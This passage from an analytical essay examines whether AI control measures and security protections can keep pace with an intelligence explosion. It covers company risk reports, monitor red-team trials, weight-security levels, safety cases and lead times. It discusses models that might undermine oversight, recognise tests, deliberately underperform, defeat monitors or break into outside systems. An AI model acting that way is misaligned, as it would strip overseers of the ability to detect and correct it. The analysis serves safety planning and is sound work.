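Even a stable arrangement would carry some risk in every generation, and faster progress brings more generations in the same time. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this risk as a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to 50%. If each generation has a 2% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, as in the earlier example, the half-life is about 34 generations. That is eight and a half years at one generation every 90 days, but only 16 months at one every 14 days.

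### What companies say about their own position

Anthropic's August report contains the most detailed public argument about where a company's controls stand. It covers the models that existed on July 15, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Six of its eight main claims about misalignment concern whether the models could cause catastrophic harm, whether they would, and whether anyone could prevent it. The last column places them in Clymer and colleagues' scheme, which is an interpretation and not Anthropic's own labelling:

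| What Anthropic assesses | Its judgement | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Inability |
| Harm from misalignment it knows about | Low | Trust |
| Severe misalignment across most situations that it has missed | Very unlikely | Trust |
| Harm from severe misalignment in particular situations that it has missed | Low | Mostly trust |
| Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or situation-specific misalignment | Likely | Control |
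| Mitigation of catastrophic harm from undiscovered misalignment across most situations | Somewhat likely | Control |

The remaining two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Control is chiefly meant for the case in the last row, where Anthropic has the least confidence in its safeguards. The low overall rating depends more on Anthropic's belief that its models are neither willing nor able to cause a catastrophe than on controls that would stop a model that was both. For the worst case, the company already seems to be relying partly on trust in its models.

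Most of the other claims depend on the one about covert capabilities, by which Anthropic means a model's ability to deliberately undermine its oversight. A lack of worrying evidence is a good sign if models can't do this, but it means much less if they can. The four limitations Anthropic lists in the report include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, that models may recognise tests more often than it realises, and that some misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company adds that models may understand how it monitors them better than its researchers think.

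Developers can check whether tests of a model's aims are reliable by finding out whether the model is capable of fooling the tests, or by planting bad behaviour in similar models and seeing whether they catch it. Redwood Research argues that neither approach, as developers now use it, gives strong evidence that the tests are reliable.

Anthropic's estimate of the risk has risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 very low but "not fully negligible". The estimate was still "very low" in February 2026, and Anthropic raised it to "low" in August, as The Next Web reports. Anthropic has not published numbers for these labels, so they show the direction of change but not how much safety margin is left.

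Outside scrutiny of this part of the report has been limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work for METR relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says METR questions the method but agrees that the risk is low.

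METR has also tested some of the controls directly, in a trial inside Anthropic described in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). A researcher standing in for a model defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, though METR thinks current models would find this very hard because monitors would see them planning it. The controls therefore depend on models continuing to plan where monitors can see. OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. A model that became harder to monitor could reduce the safety margin without scoring higher on any capability benchmark.

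Neither company claims that its controls would hold through an intelligence explosion. Anthropic doubts that Claude could safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight. According to Zinner, Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that it may lose visibility over some processes until they become difficult for any group of people "to understand and control". That could happen even if every monitor kept working, because people who no longer understand the research can't judge what the monitors flag.

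### How far advocates expect control to work

People who work on control usually make modest claims for it. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that companies could meet its standard of control for "early transformatively useful AIs", the first systems capable enough to change the world substantially, without any fundamental research breakthrough. Redwood thinks controlling those systems would greatly reduce the risk from deliberate subversion, but it does not claim that the same methods would control a system far beyond human ability.

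Buck Shlegeris's hopes for control extend somewhat further, to "moderately superintelligent" systems, but *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* expects claims about control to become hard to justify near the level of human experts. These views hold control to different standards and are compatible, since controls that no one can prove adequate may still stop many attempts. A company that only wants better odds can therefore rely on control for longer than one that wants assurance.

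Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it was not yet obvious how to make a safety case against certain threats once AI systems had sophisticated strategic abilities. This suggests that the limit depends on strategic ability, which a model may develop before or after it matches experts at research. Skill at programming doesn't guarantee skill at deception in people, and an AI system's abilities can be even more uneven.

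The range of capability in which control matters begins where an unrestrained system could do serious harm. Frontier models have probably reached that point for some harms, given that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' computers this year. The range seems to end somewhere between the level of human experts and moderately above it. Nobody has a good estimate of how wide the range is, and the width would differ for each kind of harm.

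### How long an explosion would take to cross the range

The time to cross the range is its width, measured in progress at the earlier pace, divided by the acceleration factor a.

| Width of the range | At twice the earlier pace | At four times | At ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year of progress | 6 months | 3 months | 5 weeks |
| 3 years | 18 months | 9 months | 16 weeks |
| 10 years | 5 years | 30 months | 1 year |

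If each repair took 46 days, as the longest part of OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack did, a company could make about six repairs in nine months but only two in sixteen weeks. If Davidson and Houlden's forecast is right, a software explosion would probably cross a capability range equal to three years or less of AI progress within a year, while a ten-year range might leave companies time to learn.

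A company's systems might already be near the top of the range when the explosion began. Full automation of AI research requires a system about as good as human experts at that research, which is close to the level where claims about control become hard to justify. Systems would then pass through much of the range at something like today's pace, which would give companies time to learn from failures and develop controls. But those controls might not last long once the explosion was under way. They might last longer if systems became expert researchers well before they became good at deceiving their overseers.

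Better measurements could narrow these estimates. A company could keep its controls and overseers fixed, have a strong red team test successive models against them, and record how the red team's success rate changes. Engels and colleagues' method, which they recommend applying to realistic control settings, would turn these results into an estimate of the safety margin.

Suppose the fixed controls stop 99% of attempts by one model and 97% by another that is six months of progress ahead. In Elo terms, the controls' lead has fallen from about 800 points to about 600. If the company needs them to stop at least 90%, a lead of about 380 points, the same rate of decline leaves about seven more months of progress. With a response lag of 46 days, repairs would arrive in time only if progress were less than about 4.5 times as fast as before.

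The figures are invented. A company facing an irreversible harm would need controls that stop far more than 90% of attempts. Two results also aren't enough to detect a sudden jump in ability. A model that recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed would make the margin look wider than it was, so the company would also have to measure how well its models can do this.

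## Which protections must be built before they are needed

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took 46 days to strengthen its controls and restart its largest training run. It could move that quickly because most of the work was changing software and network rules. Nobody can build a shielded data centre or design a more secure chip in 46 days. A company can add some protections when it sees a need for them, but others will be ready in time only if someone starts on them years ahead. The choice between incremental tightening and end-state design therefore depends largely on how long each protection takes to put in place.

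### Protections that take days or months

A company can change its settings and approval rules within days. Staff can withdraw an agent's permissions, require a person's consent for a risky step, or disconnect a group of computers. OpenAI now has a "Control Room" that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It works that fast because engineers had already built it into the systems that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own off switch.

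Monitoring and containment take weeks or months to set up, because engineers have to write and test software and managers have to find people to respond to alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in mid-August a significant number of OpenAI's research workloads were still paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, said the company was training frontier models with no live internet access, inside several layers of isolation that it tested continuously. If its account is accurate, OpenAI redesigned its containment in about four months at most.

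### Protection against states

Protecting a model's weights from a determined state takes much longer. The usual five-level scale for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. At level 1, a company can resist amateurs; at level 2, professional but opportunistic attackers; and at level 3, criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. At level 5, it could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states.

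RAND warned that if AI improved rapidly over the next few years, adequate security would require investments "starting today" that went well beyond what companies seemed likely to make. SecurityWeek reported that, partly because some of the hardware had yet to be developed, the necessary measures could take five years to put in place, which is 2029 counting from RAND's report.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a first draft of requirements for level 5, published in March. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from frontier AI companies. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years to spend on the operation, and a budget of up to $1 billion. One of its main uses would be to protect a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models would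 increasingly be worth more as researchers than as products.

Under the draft, a company would develop its models on a network with no outside connections. It would keep the weights in even more isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, where only approved code could run. Physical limits on outgoing data would protect the weights even if other measures failed. Staff would go through five tiers of vetting, and the chips would have to protect a model even if the computer they were in was compromised. Today's commercial chips don't fully do this, and AI companies need to influence chip designs years before they can buy the chips.

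The draft concentrates on requirements like these, which companies can't meet at short notice. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. A two-year construction programme that began when the draft appeared would finish that month, but one that began at the end of 2026 would finish nine months later.

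Companies seem to be a long way from level 5. They don't state their levels publicly, as the speaker notes in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of FAR.AI, a research organisation. The speaker guesses that most frontier companies are finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that the most advanced may have begun on parts of level 4. Sella Nevo, one of RAND's authors, points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no particular benchmark. Those plans date from 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their security since, but neither has shown outsiders what level it has reached.

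### When the work has to start

Suppose a secure facility takes 24 months to build. At the earlier pace of progress, a company must start when the threat is 24 months of progress away. If progress doubles in speed, 48 months' worth of it will occur during construction, so the company must start when the threat is 48 months of progress away. In general, the necessary distance is the lead time multiplied by the acceleration factor a. The lead times below are round figures chosen for illustration:

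| Protection | Lead time | Distance to the threat at the earlier pace | At twice the pace | At ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new approval rule | 1 week | 1 week | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| A new monitoring system | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Activating level 5 after all the groundwork | 6 months | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| A secure facility | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |
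| New security hardware | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The largest numbers assume that a tenfold pace continues, and it might not last two years, let alone five. But they show that in a fast explosion nobody could wait for a clear warning before starting construction. Even a company with all the groundwork done would have to start activating level 5 when the threat was still five years of progress away, unless it held back development during the six months that activation takes.

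Whether a protection is ready in time depends on the average pace of progress over the whole construction period, which nobody knows at the start. Suppose a company begins building a facility that takes 24 months, when the threat is also 24 months away at the current pace. Six months later, progress doubles in speed. The remaining 18 months of progress then take nine months, so the threat arrives 15 months after construction began. That is nine months before the facility is ready, even though the company measured the initial pace correctly.

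AI will speed up some of this work. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, which should shorten the time needed to build monitoring systems and repair software. AI will probably speed up construction, chip manufacturing and background checks less.

### Acting on a forecast

Company policies often require safeguards once a model has reached a given capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. This works for protections that take days or weeks to put in place. If the safeguard is a building that takes about two years to construct, the company would need to start about two years before the model reaches that capability.

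A company can instead act on the capabilities it expects its models to have. Anthropic did so in November, when it cited future models in announcing that it had met its threshold for automated research. But a company has to act early enough to leave time to build the protections. Much of what Anthropic plans to do under its policy once the threshold is met is research on security against the strongest attackers, and the resulting protections would come later.

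*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, but that dramatic gains in capability may be hard to forecast more than a year ahead. A confident forecast would therefore come too late for the slowest protections, so companies have to start building them while the danger is still only a possibility.

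How likely the danger must be to justify an early start depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that waiting would make a protection late, H the harm this would cause, and C the extra cost of starting now. Starting now is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C. If an early start costs an extra $2 billion and lateness would cause $100 billion of harm, the company should start once p exceeds 2%. It would be far too late if it waited until the threat was more likely than not to arrive before the protection.

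The same calculation explains why companies left to themselves may wait too long. Nevo points out that a company suffers only a fraction of the damage if someone compromises its systems. If it counted only a tenth of the harm in this example, it would wait until p reached 20%.

Outsiders would also struggle to make the forecast. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting, from frontier labs to leading hardware vendors, on how much research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI-generated ideas improve models. METR's study filled only part of this gap, and only for Anthropic.

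### Safety cases before a training run

A company can also refuse to train a model until someone has made a good safety case, an argument that the training will be safe. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and normally concern whether a system is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says structured safety documentation should be required earlier, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

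卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The training team writes a safety case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone else writes a "dissent report" that looks for flaws and assesses the risk independently, and the team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, the run pauses automatically. If a newly discovered vulnerability undermines the safety case, OpenAI must immediately begin pausing every run that relies on that case.

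The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often models recognise that someone is testing them, and set limits that would block a run. It also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. OpenAI partly filled this gap in November, when it announced that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release.

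If a company needs a safety case before it can train a model, a missing protection delays the run until the company can make the case. Under incremental tightening, the run would go ahead and the protection might arrive late. Requiring safety cases therefore slows training when protections aren't ready, as well as making companies prepare them.

The main difficulty is that reviewers must judge a model that doesn't exist yet. The model may gain abilities during training, so they would need to repeat the review as the run continues. OpenAI calls rigorous safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the standards of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

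The vetoes may also be weaker than they look. If three leaders each independently caught half of all unsafe runs, only one unsafe run in eight would get past them. But they work for the same company and read the same documents, so they would often miss the same things. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's plan would be enough, though he thinks fully implementing it would be "miles ahead" of present practice.

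A safety case also can't speed up a protection that is slow to build. If it showed that a run needed level 5 security, OpenAI would have to wait years for that security or accept a weaker argument that the run was safe.

### Deadlines for automated research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* sets deadlines for some of these protections. It grew out of a two-day workshop where 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government policy agreed on four measures and two thresholds by which companies should have them in place.

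A company crosses the first threshold when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic may already have crossed it. If Kwa's disputed estimate of the gain from coding agents is right, losing them would cut the company's output by more than half.

The second threshold is much higher. AI agents would have to be able to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly (for example, within about a year), using less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run and help from only a handful of people. Catastrophic capabilities are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer, Duan and colleagues accept that AI may never cross this threshold if software improvements alone don't produce rapid gains.

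| Measure | Needed by | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models and judges them safe | First threshold | Months |
| Tools detect AI agents seriously misusing computing power | First threshold | Months |
| The company quickly tells its government about potentially catastrophic risks, including those from models used only internally | Second threshold | Days for the company; much longer if governments need new powers to respond |
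| Security stops AI systems, insiders and well-resourced attackers from stealing critical AI software | Second threshold | Years |

Only the last lead time comes from the paper. The others are rough guesses based on the kind of work involved. The paper also recommends strengthening control and security step by step as automation increases, so it combines fixed deadlines for the essential protections with continual adjustment between those deadlines.

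Its thresholds depend on what AI can do. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, asks a somewhat different question in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*: how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations would make a practical trigger because a company knows, without a forecast, how it has arranged its own systems, such as whether an agent can start a training run without asking anyone. It can also put off a risky arrangement until its protections are ready, which is easier than making a trained model less capable.

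Sarma and colleagues look for policies that would work well across a range of possible paths for AI development. This is a sensible standard for protections that take years to build. Protecting weights from theft is worthwhile whether or not an intelligence explosion happens, because frontier models are already worth stealing. Containment designed around one imagined superintelligence would be useful only if the future resembled that guess.

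### What building early costs

Nevo estimates that full-scale level 5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. They would also slow research. OpenAI's much less demanding changes this summer caused substantial costs and delays, and its monitoring also uses computing power.

The restrictions at level 5 would be more severe. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues concede might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Outside data would have to wait for screening and human review, though nobody can yet reliably detect material planted by a sophisticated attacker.

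The money might also go to the wrong protection. The best-developed plans address the theft of weights, but in a software explosion better algorithms could be worth as much as any one model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that research know-how can't usually be isolated like a set of weights, because it's spread across code, documents and people's heads. Some of it can leak in a brief conversation. The level 5 draft aims to protect research as well as weights, but secure storage alone can't do that.

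The gap is more serious for AI control. According to the draft, misaligned models are a kind of insider threat, and many defences against states should work against them too. But it leaves measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions. A company could therefore spend billions reaching level 5 and still lack some of the protection it needs against its own systems.

Rules written early can also go out of date. Much of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dated from 2023, and in August the company was rewriting it as its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

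Companies and governments can limit these losses by building in stages. Nevo recommends developing the tools for level 5 without necessarily deploying all of them, and starting with small pilot facilities that can run models but not pretrain them. The pilots would expose design problems before anyone paid for a full-scale version. In an emergency, they could also house a model found after training to need much stronger protection.

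### Starting the slow work now

A mixed strategy follows from these lead times. Companies and governments would start now on protections that take years, including secure buildings, better chips and a pool of vetted staff. Companies would keep adjusting the faster ones, including permissions, approval rules and most monitoring, as they learned from tests and incidents.

OpenAI's 2025 framework is useful for deciding which protections to build early, since a long lead time alone doesn't justify building one. It gives priority to preparing for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion covers failures that nobody could repair afterwards, and critics of incremental tightening most want advance preparation for these. Theft of model weights meets this criterion because no company can recall a stolen copy.

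The main advantage of building protections early is that companies don't have to predict threats as far ahead. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, a company that needed two years to build a facility would have to decide to build it when the threat was still 48 months away at the earlier pace. If the facility already existed and took six months to activate, the company could wait until the threat was 12 months away at the earlier pace. But six months is realistic only if someone has already paid for the building and the hardware, which isn't cheap.

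Competition affects preparation and activation differently. A company can design a facility, vet staff and negotiate with chip makers without slowing its research, so its rivals gain little. It would find it much harder to pay for full-scale facilities on its own. Nevo thinks they are unlikely to be built without government support, and proposes that the government own them and run them with industry, much as it does with national laboratories. He estimates that the wider programme would take two to three years.

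Activating the protections is the hardest step for a company to take alone, because moving all its research behind level 5 restrictions would slow its work every day while its rivals carried on as before. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays this year, including Anthropic's postponement of pretraining, but those delays were temporary.

Companies would find it easier to activate strong protections if their rivals had to do the same. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's argument that international standards would help solve such collective-action problems. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. The body could specify when its members must activate level 5, but it would not by itself bind companies that didn't join.

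If a protection that takes a long time to build isn't ready when a company needs it, the company has to rely on protections it can put in place quickly, and the most dependable of those is to stop work. If a secure facility were nine months late, the company would have to pause its most dangerous work for nine months, far longer than any pause OpenAI or Anthropic has announced so far.
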